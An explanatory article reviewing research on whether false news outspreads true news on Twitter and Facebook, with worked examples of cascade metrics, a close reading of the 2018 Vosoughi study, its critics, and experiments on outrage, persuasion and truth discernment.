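# Does Falsehood Outspread Truth on Social Networks? The Evidence and What It Implies for AI

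## How spread on a social network is measured

Researchers disagree about whether false news spreads further than true news on social networks such as Twitter (now X) and Facebook. The best-known study, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), compared fact-checked claims on Twitter and concluded that the false ones travelled farther and faster. *Science* headed its summary "Lies spread faster than the truth", and the finding became common knowledge in roughly that form. The question matters to people who set platform rules, who would need a different remedy if false news spreads further because of ordinary people's taste in news than if bots or a few reckless accounts are responsible. It also matters for AI, because software that writes convincing falsehoods cheaply is a bigger worry if readers share those falsehoods more eagerly than the truth. But "spread"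 can mean several things, and different measures of it can give different results.

### A cascade worked by hand

The basic unit is the cascade, which consists of one original post and all the reposts that descend from it. If two people independently post the same claim, they start two cascades. A post that nobody reposts is a cascade of size one.

Suppose Ana posts a claim. Ben and Cara repost it from her. Dev and Ella repost it from Ben, Finn and Gita repost it from Cara, and Hugo reposts it from Dev. Ana's post and these reposts form a cascade. Its size, the number of users in it, is 8. Its depth, the number of reposts in the longest chain, is 3 (Ana to Ben to Dev to Hugo). Its breadth at each step from Ana is the number of users at that step. The breadths here are 1, 2, 4 and 1, so the maximum breadth is 4.

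The remaining measure, structural virality, takes more work. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, adapted it from a quantity that chemists had used since the 1940s. It is the average distance between all pairs of users in the tree:

v(T) = (1 / n(n−1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of users and dᵢⱼ is the number of links on the shortest path between users i and j. The sum runs over ordered pairs, so Ana to Ben and Ben to Ana both count. Eight users make 8 × 7 = 56 pairs.

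| User | Reposted from | Distances to the other seven | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | (original post) | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 13 |
| Ben | Ana | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 13 |
| Cara | Ana | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 15 |
| Dev | Ben | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 17 |
| Ella | Ben | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 19 |
| Finn | Cara | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 21 |
| Gita | Cara | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 21 |
| Hugo | Dev | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 23 |

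The sums add up to 142, and 142 / 56 is 2.54. (The sample cascade in the supplement to *The spread of true and false news online* has the same four measurements.)

The same eight people can form different cascades, depending on who got the post from whom. If all seven others repost directly from Ana, the cascade is a pure broadcast with depth 1 and maximum breadth 7. Ana's distances to the others sum to 7 and each other person's sum to 13, for a total of 98 and a structural virality of 1.75. If each person instead reposts from the one before, the cascade is a single chain with depth 7 and maximum breadth 1. The distances then sum to 168, and structural virality is 3. These are the lowest and highest structural virality values possible with eight people. Size is 8 in every case, so a count of reposts cannot distinguish a celebrity's announcement from a rumor that friends pass along one by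 one.

Goel and colleagues rejected depth as a simpler alternative to structural virality because a single long branch can distort it. If 990 people repost directly from an author and a separate chain of reposts from the author runs ten users long, the depth is 10, but structural virality is only about 2.09, close to the value of 2 that a very large broadcast approaches. Structural virality can also give odd results, such as a high score for two big broadcasts joined by a long thin path, which few people would call viral.

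Its maximum also rises with cascade size, since a chain of 80 people can score far higher than a chain of 8. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, a study of the system in which X users write and rate notes correcting posts, therefore standardizes the measure by cascade size. Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news* points out that bigger cascades are usually also broader and deeper, which is why some analysts compare only cascades of equal size (size matching).

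### Who reposted from whom

In the worked example, we knew that Hugo got the post from Dev. Outside researchers don't have this information for Twitter, because the company's data credit every repost to the original author. Every cascade therefore looks like a broadcast in the raw data, and researchers have to infer the tree.

Vosoughi and colleagues inferred who reposted from whom by looking at who follows whom. If Hugo follows Dev but not Ana, and reposted after Dev did, they treated Hugo's repost as coming from Dev. This assumes that people repost only from accounts they follow. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, object that people also find posts through search, word of mouth and algorithmic feeds, and that at least half of X's "For You" feed now comes from accounts the user does not follow. I expect this objection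 to matter more for today's X than for the Twitter of 2006 to 2016, but it applies to both.

To see how much the assumption matters, they rebuilt 40,839 cascades from the 2018 data another way. For each repost, their method picks a source at random from the earlier users, favoring those who have many followers and those who posted recently. They made 100 versions of every cascade at each of nine settings of these weights. For cascades of more than about 100 users, fewer than a fifth of all the links in either the new trees or the 2018 trees appeared in both. Putting more weight on recency made cascades deeper, narrower and more structurally viral.

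DeVerna and colleagues do not claim that their trees are more accurate, since nobody has the true trees to check against. Their result also does not overturn a comparison between true and false stories, because an error that affects both alike would leave their order unchanged. But findings about size on Twitter deserve more trust than findings about depth, breadth and structural virality, because size is counted and the others are estimated. For Facebook, however, researchers working with its parent company, Meta, have used internal records of whose reshare button each person clicked, although even those records cannot show which earlier sighting of a post prompted the click.

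### Reading the distributions

Cascade sizes are extremely unequal. Goel and colleagues followed about a billion postings of links on Twitter in 2011 and 2012 and found an average cascade size of 1.3 users. About one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 users, and about one in 100,000 reached 1,000.

The mean size of a cascade can mislead when a few posts spread widely and most don't spread at all. If 999 posts get no reposts and one draws in 10,000 users, the mean size is about 11, which is far from the size of any of them. The 2018 data are similarly skewed. The user totals in the supplement to *The spread of true and false news online* give a mean of about 43 users for a false cascade and 8 for a true one, but the median is 1 for both because most posts of either kind got no reposts.

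Researchers plot the whole distribution of cascade sizes, usually as a complementary cumulative distribution function (CCDF). For each size x on the horizontal axis, the curve shows the share of cascades larger than x. For ten cascades of sizes 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 8 and 200, the curve is at 40% at size 1, 30% at size 2, 20% at size 3 and 10% at size 8, then stays flat until size 200. Both axes are normally logarithmic, which makes the few very large cascades easier to see.

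If the curve for false posts lies above the curve for true posts at 1,000 users, a larger share of false cascades than true ones reached more than 1,000 users. True cascades of that size could still outnumber false ones if people posted many more true claims. The right-hand end of such a plot is also based on very few cases. At the 0.01% mark, a curve for the 82,605 false cascades in the 2018 data depends on about eight of them.

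Speed is harder to plot because it has to be measured to a chosen endpoint. The usual method is to record how many minutes each cascade took to reach a given size or depth, then average over the cascades that reached it. A comparison of speeds at 1,500 users therefore leaves out nearly every post, and it can rest on a handful of cascades on one side.

Many of these studies use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) test to decide whether two curves differ. Its statistic, D, is the largest vertical gap between the curves. The test gives the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. A low probability is evidence that the distributions differ, but it does not show where, why, or whether the difference is big enough to matter.

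Whether a gap between true and false cascades is statistically significant depends heavily on sample size. With 100 cascades of each kind, the gap must be about 19 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 82,605 false and 24,409 true cascades, about one point is enough. *Too Big to Fail*, a commentary on research with very large samples, warns that p-values "go quickly to zero" and that researchers can end up claiming support for results of no practical significance. Vosoughi and colleagues report a K-S gap of 0.004, less than half a percentage point, in how often the users behind true and false cascades had verified accounts. This gap is significant at the 0.001 level.

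The gap for cascade size is much larger, at D = 0.134. This is the difference between the 38.6% of false cascades that got at least one repost and the 25.2% of true ones that did. The test result therefore reflects whether anyone reposted a claim at all, and comparing the giant cascades requires looking at the curves themselves. The standard K-S test also treats each cascade as an independent draw, but these 107,014 cascades came from only 2,189 stories. Cascades of the same story tend to resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is greater than the p-value suggests.

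### Five claims in one slogan

"Lies spread faster than the truth" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the next:

1. A false post gets more reposts than a true post. To check this, one compares the sizes of cascades.
2. A false post travels faster. This takes the time to reach a given size or depth.
3. False stories gain more shares in total. Here one has to add up every cascade of every story, true and false.
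4. People see more falsehood than truth. This is a matter of exposure, meaning how often content is on people's screens, whether or not they share it.
5. People come to believe the falsehoods. Only surveys or experiments can measure that.

Content can spread deeply without spreading quickly. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) examined about a billion posts that US adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. Misinformation spread more slowly than other content but still reached millions of people through long chains of user-to-user sharing.

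Getting from spread per post to total spread requires two more counts. The first is the number of cascades per story. A rumor that ten people post separately, with no reposts, has ten cascades of size one, while a rumor that two people post and a hundred others repost each time has only two, both large. In the 2018 data, a greater share of true stories than of false ones had more than 1,000 cascades, which works against any advantage false stories have per cascade. Vosoughi and colleagues also acknowledge in a note that an earlier Facebook study found more shares per rumor for true rumors than for false ones, though they thought its sample was too small and too early to be definitive. The second count is the number of true and false posts. If a false post gets ten reposts and a true post gets five, but people write twenty true posts for every false one, true posts get a hundred reposts for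 every ten that false posts get.

Shares are a poor measure of what people see. Someone who views a post without resharing it is not part of the cascade, and González-Bailón and colleagues note that most users view far more than they reshare. They count these viewers separately, as the post's reach. On Facebook, a personal account could have at most 5,000 friends, while CNN's page had about 40 million followers, so a huge audience can see a post on that page even if very few people reshare it. The same researchers say that no earlier study of online diffusion had data on views. When Vosoughi and colleagues write that falsehood "reached" more people, they mean more people retweeted it.

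Reposts measure belief even less directly. Vosoughi and colleagues excluded replies and quotations from their cascades because they reasoned that a plain retweet generally means the user agrees with the content. That assumption may often be right, but it doesn't cover people who saw the claim and didn't retweet it. Even users who agree with a post may have shared it because they already held the belief. To show that seeing a falsehood changed someone's mind, researchers need to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not, and a record of reposts does not provide that comparison.

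## The case that falsehood spreads further: the 2018 Twitter study

The study grew out of the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, Dizikes reports in *False news travels faster than true stories on Twitter*, published by MIT's news office. Soroush Vosoughi, then a doctoral student at MIT, followed the aftermath on Twitter and later realized that much of what he had read was false rumor. He and two of his advisers, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, set out to compare how true and false stories travel. Twitter funded the work and gave them its full historical archive. Roy was the company's chief media scientist from 2013 to 2017. Most earlier researchers had followed one rumor, or several rumors about one disaster. With the archive, Vosoughi and colleagues could look for every fact-checked story since 2006. They found about 126,000 cascades involving about 3 million people.

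### How they built the sample

Vosoughi and colleagues counted as news any claim made on Twitter, whether by a reporter, a politician or a stranger. Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021) later reanalyzed the same cascades in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media*, and give as one false example a tweet that blamed Obamacare for five-hour waits in California emergency rooms. Vosoughi and colleagues had considered limiting the study to reliable outlets, but conservative and liberal Americans disagree about which outlets those are. They also found no correlation between the share of Americans who trust an outlet and the share of its fact-checked stories that turned out true.

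The study took its verdicts from six fact-checking sites, including Snopes, PolitiFact and FactCheck.org. It converted each site's ratings to a five-point scale and treated the bottom two points as false, the top two as true and the middle as mixed. When two sites had checked the same claim, their verdicts agreed 95 to 98% of the time. Every disagreement was between a mixed verdict and a true or false one.

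Finding the tweets was harder. People often answer a dubious tweet with a link to a fact-check, so the researchers looked for these replies. They collected about 500,000 tweets that linked to one of the six sites, kept those that replied directly to another tweet, and treated the tweet being answered as a possible rumor. They dropped any original tweet that itself linked to a fact-check, since its claim had already been checked. Software then scored how closely each remaining tweet matched the fact-check's headline. The researchers discarded matches below 0.5, inspected those between 0.5 and 0.9 by hand, and accepted those above 0.9.

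Finally, they searched the archive for other original tweets with the same image, link or text, and collected all their retweets. A single reply with a fact-check link could therefore bring hundreds of cascades of the same story into the sample. After removing accounts that looked like bots, they had 82,605 false cascades, 24,409 true ones and 19,287 mixed ones. The earliest cascade dates from October 2008, although the archive goes back to 2006.

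### What they found

Falsehood's lead was modest among the smallest cascades and much larger among the biggest. True and false claims differed by about 13 percentage points in how often a cascade got any retweet. Among the cascades that did get one, the user totals imply an average of about 109 users for false claims and 30 for true claims. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades (about 826 of them) routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. The upper figure is too high, since the largest false cascade had 46,895 users, but the largest true one had only 1,649. Aral told Dizikes that falsehood led "in many cases by an order of magnitude", which fits the biggest cascades much better than the typical ones.

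The big false cascades were also broader and deeper than the true ones. The broadest false cascade had 29,527 users at a single step, compared with 1,559 for the broadest true cascade. The deepest false cascade reached 24 steps. Vosoughi and colleagues write that no true cascade went deeper than 10, though their supplement lists one with a depth of 12. The depths are less certain than the sizes because they come from inferred trees.

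The study's best-known result on speed is that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They also took about 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10. The largest true cascade reached only 1,649 users, so the sixfold gap describes a very small set of unusually successful true stories and is weak evidence about how fast an ordinary true tweet spreads.

False political news did best of all. It reached 20,000 people nearly three times as fast as other false news reached 10,000. The supplement's counts also allow a comparison of true and false claims within politics and outside it:

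| Cascades | Number | Got at least one retweet | Largest cascade (users) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, political | 27,600 | 62.7% | 46,895 |
| True, political | 9,520 | 37.0% | 1,649 |
| False, other topics | 55,005 | 26.5% | 35,016 |
| True, other topics | 14,889 | 17.6% | 1,647 |

Falsehood leads in both halves of the table. The split between politics and other subjects can't explain this, because politics made up 39% of the true cascades and only 33% of the false ones. But subject matters about as much as truth does. True political claims got a retweet more often than false claims about other subjects. Individual stories also varied widely around these averages. Only about 20% of false cascades about urban legends got any retweet, but one reached 34,919 users.

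Vosoughi and colleagues found that users in false cascades had fewer followers than users in true ones, followed fewer people, tweeted less, had newer accounts and were less often verified. This counts against the explanation that falsehood spread further because the people spreading it had bigger audiences. But the comparison covers everyone who retweeted as well as the people who started the cascades. Any cascade that grows very large will draw in many people with small followings, so the low follower counts could partly be a result of wide spread. A better test would hold the original poster's characteristics fixed.

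The researchers did this with a logistic regression on about 3.7 million observations, each an occasion on which a user could have retweeted a rumor:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁F + (terms for followers, accounts followed, account age, activity and verified status)

Here p is the probability of a retweet, and F is 1 for a false rumor and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β₁ was 0.535. Raising e to that power gives 1.71, the source of the widely repeated claim that falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted than the truth.

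The 1.71 is an odds ratio, so it multiplies the odds of a retweet, p / (1 − p), rather than the probability p. Odds and probability are nearly equal when retweets are rare, so if a true tweet has a 1% chance of a retweet, the false tweet has about a 1.7% chance. But if the true tweet has a 20% chance, the false one has about a 30% chance, which is only 50% more. Retweets were not rare in this model. The reported fit is possible only if at least about one in six observations was a retweet, because otherwise a model with no predictors would have fitted better. On that basis, false rumors were at most about 60% more likely to get a retweet on average.

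The comparison group is also broader than the slogan suggests, since F is 0 for mixed rumors as well as true ones. Mixed cascades got a first retweet less often than true ones (21% against 25%) but were larger on average, so how including them changes the estimate is unclear. Even with these caveats, the effect of falsehood is substantial, though smaller than that of a verified account, which had an odds ratio of 4.16.

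False news still spread further than true news in several further checks by Vosoughi and colleagues. They allowed for the similarity of cascades about the same story and examined a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking site had covered. They also put the bots back in, removed every cascade that a bot had started, and changed the bot detector and its threshold.

### Spread per post and spread per story

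All of these results compare cascades, and a story can have many. Vosoughi and colleagues illustrate this with rumor A, which has ten posts and no retweets, and rumor B, which has two posts with a hundred retweets each. B spreads much further per post. But if 300 people had posted A, it would have involved more people in total than B, even without any retweets.

Something like this did happen with a few true stories, since true rumors were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 separate cascades. But the totals in the supplement suggest that this did not offset the larger false cascades:

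| Verdict | Stories | Cascades per story | Users per cascade | Users per story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False | 1,699 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 2,075 |
| True | 490 | 49.8 | 8.3 | 413 |
| Mixed | 259 | 74.5 | 15.9 | 1,185 |

(These figures count a person once for each cascade he or she joined.)

True and false stories had almost the same number of cascades on average, so false stories' lead per post carried over to whole stories, at about five to one. Too few stories had more than 1,000 cascades to change this. There were 24,409 true cascades in all, so at most 24 true stories can have had that many. But the averages depend heavily on a few huge cascades, so a typical false story will have had a smaller lead, or none.

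The difference between total spread and spread per post was clearer on Facebook. *Rumor Cascades* (Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) tracked photos that carried rumors listed on Snopes, and estimated that true rumors averaged 163 shares per upload and false ones 108. However, 62% of the rumor cascades were false and only 9% were true. On those figures, false rumors would have collected more than four times as many shares in total, despite averaging fewer per upload. Common categories of rumor could also average fewer shares than rare ones. Fake or mislabeled photos were the second most common kind but averaged 61 shares per upload, while chain letters and inspirational stories were much rarer and averaged over 250.

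In a note on this study, Vosoughi and colleagues describe the Facebook result as "shares per rumor" and add that more shares per rumor need not mean deeper, broader or faster spread. But Friggeri and colleagues report shares per upload, which is essentially cascade size. False rumors had larger cascades than true ones on Twitter and smaller ones on Facebook, so the two findings conflict more directly than Vosoughi and colleagues imply.

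### Novelty as an explanation

The posters' audiences did not explain the gap on Twitter, so Vosoughi and colleagues looked at the stories themselves and proposed that false ones spread further because they are more novel. New information is more useful than old, and passing it on makes a person look well informed, so people should be more willing to share it.

To measure novelty, the researchers took 4,769 users who had retweeted a rumor, 3,870 a false one and 899 a true one. They then randomly sampled 24,577 tweets from the 60 days before each retweet, all from accounts the user followed. A topic model, a program that learns from word patterns which subjects a text covers, described every tweet as a mixture of 200 topics. A rumor counted as novel if its mixture was far from that of the tweets the user had recently been shown.

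A small example with three topics shows how this works. Suppose a user's feed is 80% politics, 10% sport and 10% music. Rumor 1 is 70% politics, 20% sport and 10% music. Rumor 2 is 10% politics, 10% sport and 80% music. The researchers used three measures of distance, in which r is the rumor's mixture and b is the feed's:

| Measure | Formula | Rumor 1 | Rumor 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information uniqueness | 1 − cos(r, b) | 0.01 | 0.74 |
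| Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over both directions | ½ [Σ r log(r/b) + Σ b log(b/r)] | 0.04 | 1.46 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | −log Σ √(r × b) | 0.01 | 0.41 |

All three measures rate rumor 2 as much more novel for this user.

False rumors scored higher than true ones on every measure in the real data. The K-S gaps were 0.457, 0.433 and 0.415, about three times the gap in cascade size and among the largest differences between true and false stories in the study.

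It is less certain that novelty led people to retweet. The sample has only about five earlier tweets per user, a small part of what someone would have seen in two months. The method also detects new topics, not new facts, so a false report that a well-known senator had died would get a low novelty score in a feed full of politics, however astonishing the reader found it. Most importantly, everyone in the sample had retweeted the rumor in question. Testing whether novelty makes a retweet more likely would also require data on rumors that people saw and ignored. Vosoughi and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that they "cannot claim that novelty causes retweets" or that it is the only reason false news gets more of them.

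### The emotions in replies

Readers may not notice that a story differs from the rest of their feed, so the researchers also looked for signs of surprise in replies. They compared the words in replies to 18,645 false and 3,499 true rumor tweets with a dictionary that links about 140,000 English words to eight emotions. Replies to false rumors had a larger share of words linked to surprise (a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.205) and disgust (0.102). Replies to true rumors had larger shares of words linked to sadness, anticipation, joy and trust, but these differences were smaller (0.037 to 0.061).

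This fits the novelty account, but word counts are a crude way to detect emotion. In the examples Pröllochs and colleagues give, "police" counts toward trust, "earthquake" toward surprise and "food" toward joy. When they asked people to rate the emotions in a set of rumors, the ratings correlated with the word-count scores at only 0.13, though they count this as support for the method because the correlation was positive and statistically significant. A surprised reply could also come from someone who doesn't believe the claim. Replies to false rumors had 13% more words of disagreement than replies to true ones, though such words were rare in both.

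Pröllochs and colleagues also asked which emotions accompany large cascades, a question the 2018 comparison left open. They modeled the size, lifetime and structural virality of the same cascades, controlling for the poster's influence and for differences between stories. False rumors had the greatest advantage over true ones when the replies leaned toward anger, anticipation and trust. The pattern reversed, with smaller effects, for surprise, fear and disgust, which is the opposite of what we would expect if surprise and disgust made falsehoods spread. False rumors also spread more widely when the language was more positive, with 61% more users for an increase of one standard deviation.

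The researchers stress that these are associations, and the direction of cause is unclear because the emotion scores come from replies. A cascade that reaches tens of thousands of strangers may attract different replies from one that stays among friends. *Moral Emotions Shape the Virality of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2022) avoids this problem by scoring the original tweet, and reports that moral emotions in it affect how far false rumors about the pandemic spread. Together, the studies give decent support to the idea that emotion matters, but little to the idea that surprise is the emotion responsible.

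### Outrage

In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) tested one emotion, moral outrage, in much more detail. They define it as a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived moral wrong. They reasoned that outrage gets attention and that people can use it to show loyalty or take a moral stand, whether or not the story is accurate. They ran eight observational studies, with 1,063,298 links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets, and two experiments with 1,475 participants. The observational studies counted a link as misinformation if professional raters had judged the website to be of low quality, whereas the 2018 study used verdicts on individual claims.

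The researchers measured outrage on Facebook by counting "angry" reactions, and on Twitter by using software that detects outrage in responses. On both platforms, links to low-quality sites provoked more outrage than links to trustworthy ones. On Twitter, the odds that responses contained outrage were between 1.35 and 2.66 times as high for low-quality sites, depending on the dataset. One pair of studies compared only links posted by the same users, to rule out the possibility that misinformation just circulates among angrier people. In that comparison, the odds on Twitter were 1.57 times as high.

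Posts that drew more outrage were also shared more, for both misinformation and reliable news. On Facebook the link between angry reactions and shares was slightly stronger for misinformation (an average coefficient of 0.59, compared with 0.52 for trustworthy sources). On Twitter it was stronger for misinformation in two datasets and for trustworthy news in the third. Widely seen posts tend to collect more angry responses and more shares, which could inflate these figures, but the Facebook result held when McLoughlin and colleagues controlled for audience size. They also point out that ranking algorithms may promote a post because it gets angry responses, even when the anger is directed at the falsehood.

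Facebook's data include how often people shared a link without opening it. Angry reactions predicted this kind of sharing for both types of source. The relationship was stronger for misinformation, but in two of the three datasets the difference was tiny (0.33 against 0.31, and 0.31 against 0.30). Other emotional reactions had similar effects, so this part of the result is not specific to outrage.

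The experiments are better evidence of cause, because the researchers chose what people saw. Participants read 20 headlines that fact-checkers had rated true or false, half of which had provoked high outrage in a pilot test. In the first experiment, 730 people rated how likely they would be to share each headline. They were more willing to share high-outrage headlines, but their willingness did not differ significantly between true and false headlines, and neither did the effect of outrage. In the second, 745 people rated the headlines' accuracy. They could tell true headlines from false ones to some extent, and outrage did not significantly affect how well they did so.

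These were stated intentions about selected headlines, so they may not match what people do in their own feeds. Still, they suggest that people share what outrages them, true or false, rather than having a general preference for falsehood. Someone inventing a story can make it as outrageous as they like because they aren't limited, as a reporter is, to what happened.

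## The case that the finding has been stretched too far

The study's critics don't deny that people who make stories up have this freedom. The philosopher Maarten Boudry considers it falsehood's main advantage. He also accepts the 2018 figures but objects to how others have interpreted them. One group of critics says the study compared disputed claims, which are only a small part of the news. Another says falsehood spreads differently on different platforms, so a result from Twitter cannot show how it spreads in general.

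### Disputed claims and ordinary news

In the week the study came out, Alexios Mantzarlis, a former fact-checker, criticized the first headlines about it in a piece for the journalism institute Poynter (2018). The BBC wrote that false stories "reached more people than the truth", PBS ran "False news travels 6 times faster on Twitter than truthful news", and Reuters reported that false news was 70% more likely to spread. The last two also stretch the study's figures. Mantzarlis's complaint, which applies to all three, was that the study compared claims that fact-checkers rated false with claims they rated true, and fact-checkers never look at most true news because nobody doubts it. He suggested replacing "the truth" with "fact-checked news found to be true", which is clunky but accurate.

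The misinformation researcher Sacha Altay and two colleagues developed this argument in 2023, pointing out that uncontested news can be extremely viral. The wedding of Prince Harry and Meghan Markle drew at least 6.9 million interactions on Facebook, and a picture of Lionel Messi with the 2022 World Cup trophy got 75 million likes on Instagram. They don't reject the 2018 result for fact-checked news, but they argue that whether falsehood outspreads truth depends on what researchers count as true and false. For example, a 2016 BuzzFeed analysis found that fake news got more engagement on Facebook than real news before the US election, but the order reversed when a later researcher removed hyperpartisan outlets from the fake category.

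These examples show how much the 2018 sample left out, but they also raise a problem for the critics, because a picture of a footballer is not really a news claim. If every accurate post counts as truth, truth will come out ahead almost automatically, and we learn little about what happens when a true report and a false one compete for the same readers.

In Marginal Revolution's *Does fake news spread faster on Twitter?* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that the study covers only rumor cascades, so it can't give the ratio of fake to real news. He adds that real news may have most of its influence in other ways. For example, he writes, most people believe that 2 + 2 = 4, but probably not because a rumor reached them.

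Cowen also distinguishes average effects from marginal ones. The study measured how far false rumors spread on average, which doesn't tell us how far one more would spread. "Hillary Clinton is Satan" may have been a powerful rumor, but "2 + 2 = 5" would get few retweets. He compares this to the film business, where children's films used to earn more than films for adults. A studio could not get rich just by making more of them, because a few hits may have taken most of the audience. The 2018 data fit this comparison well, since most false cascades got no retweets and a small number became enormous. Doubling the supply of false claims would therefore not necessarily double their spread.

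Cowen thought the researchers had written nothing literally incorrect but had done little to prevent likely misreadings. That seems fair, and perhaps a little generous, because their abstract compares falsehood with "the truth in all categories of information" in a sentence that doesn't mention fact-checkers. The News Literacy Project's *Online, falsehoods spread faster than facts* quotes it under the line "In the footrace between truth and falsehood, falsehood wins." But Poynter reported that Aral used Twitter that week to confirm the limits of the sample.

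The broad version has since appeared in research papers. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), a paper on how people feel about falsehoods from chatbots, cites the 2018 study as showing that false information spreads faster, deeper and more broadly than truthful information on "social media", without mentioning fact-checked claims or Twitter. *Illusory implications*, a psychology paper on how passing exposure to an idea can create beliefs, refers to fake news that "appears to outpace the spread of factual news". Cowen joked that the slogan's own success was the best evidence for it, since incorrect readings of the study had spread faster than correct ones.

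### What the platform allows

González-Bailón and colleagues raise an objection that would apply even if every headline had described the sample correctly. Posts can travel only through the channels a platform provides, and the platform's owner decides how many people each channel can reach and which posts to hold back. They write that in such a system there is "nothing intrinsic to misinformation that will make it spread in a particular way".

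Most cascades in the 2018 study were broad and shallow. González-Bailón and colleagues attribute this to Twitter's follower rules, which let an account have unlimited followers, so one post could reach a huge audience in a single step. A limit on friends, like Facebook's for personal accounts, makes that pattern much less likely.

Moderation can change the pattern again. In 2020 Facebook counted a "strike" against a Page (the kind of account that brands and celebrities use) when a fact-checker rated one of its posts false or altered. After two strikes within 90 days, Facebook made the Page's later posts less visible. Discussion groups faced the same penalty after three strikes, but personal accounts did not face it to the same extent. With the larger channels restricted, misinformation would tend to travel from friend to friend. An observer who didn't know about the policy might conclude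 that falsehood naturally spreads by word of mouth.

González-Bailón and colleagues call this the simplest explanation but can't prove it, because they could not separate the effects of moderation from those of audience size, posting habits and the ranking algorithm. Meta also did not give the academics the further details they requested about its emergency measures. They propose a test based on Facebook's extension of the strikes policy to personal accounts in 2021. If the policy was responsible, the friend-to-friend pattern should have faded afterward.

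The argument explains the shape of cascades better than it explains the difference between true and false ones. True and false claims spread on Twitter through the same retweet button and follower rules, so the design alone can't account for a gap between them. For the platform to cause one, moderators would have to treat the two differently, or the design would have to favor something more common in falsehoods, such as outrage. González-Bailón and colleagues allow for this, since they accept that psychological and social factors affect what people choose to share.

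### Do people prefer the truth?

Boudry argues that people misread the study. He also holds that people prefer true information, other things being equal, and that falsehoods spread despite being false. Researchers can test this by showing people true and false messages outside social media.

In *Truth over falsehood*, Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 4,607 participants. In the first two, short messages were written to persuade people of a claim. In the other two, they were written to attract as much attention as possible. People wrote the messages in the first and third experiments, and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, wrote them in the second and fourth. The instructions were to use true information, false information, or whatever the writer liked. For the human writers, "true" meant what they believed to be true.

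Ten other participants then rated each message on five-point scales for qualities such as truthfulness, interest and willingness to share. They also recorded how strongly they believed the claim before and after reading, which gave a change in belief between −100 and 100. Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting dataset in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*.

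Truthful messages did better than false ones in all four experiments. Raters found them more persuasive and more interesting, changed their beliefs more after reading them, and were more willing to share them. False messages often made people believe the claim less, as Setionago (2026) reports in *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*. People who wrote persuasive messages without restrictions mostly stuck to the truth, and raters judged their messages nearly as truthful as those from writers told to be accurate. Writers who wanted attention were slightly less truthful, but their messages were no more engaging, and raters were no more willing to share them.

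However, positive emotion and social engagement best explained why people wanted to share a message, while perceived truth best explained whether it persuaded them. A falsehood could therefore still spread well if it makes people feel good or gives friends something to talk about.

A larger problem is that the experiments compare typical messages, whereas falsehood's lead on Twitter was greatest among the biggest cascades. Someone who has to invent a falsehood for an experiment may produce a poor one. The false rumors that reached tens of thousands of Twitter users were the most successful of a very large number. Truths could easily spread better on average in an experiment even if the most successful lies outspread the most successful truths online. Fay and colleagues' preprint, *Truth Wins*, concluded that "in the marketplace of ideas, truth wins". The published version describes a "competitive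 edge" instead, which the evidence supports better.

Other studies also find that truth has an advantage in persuasion, though a qualified one. In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, participants agreed more with true statements about climate change than with false ones and found them more persuasive. Manipulative rhetoric barely changed how persuasive the false statements were, and it made the true ones less persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) pooled four experiments in which AI or human persuaders argued for true or false answers. The AI persuaders succeeded more often when they argued for the truth, though the planned analyses had found only limited evidence of this. Writers can also mislead people without lying. In *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*,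 a 2025 experiment by Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, false claims influenced opinion no more than true but one-sided ones.

Perceived truth may also matter less in real arguments. Hoang and colleagues used language models to rate comments from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. They trained a program to predict which comments had succeeded. Interest and shareability predicted success better than the other six qualities they tested, including apparent truthfulness.

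The evidence that people can recognize the truth is much stronger. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025), Pfänder and Altay combined 303 results from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants had rated the accuracy of real news items, usually headlines, some true and some that fact-checkers had found false. Pfänder and Altay measured discernment, which is the average accuracy rating of true news minus that of false news. They also measured skepticism bias, which is the average error in rating true news minus the average error in rating false news. On a scale from 0 to 1, a perfect rating is 1 for true news and 0 for false news. If people rate true news at 0.60 on average and false news at 0.36, discernment is 0.24. The errors are 0.40 for true news and 0.36 for false news, so the skepticism bias is 0.04.

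Across all the studies, discernment was d = 1.12, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen rating of a true item is higher than one of a false item about 79% of the time. True news was rated higher in all but five of the 303 results. People were somewhat more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news, a skepticism bias of d = 0.32. They were much more skeptical of news that went against their politics, but they distinguished true from false about equally well in either case.

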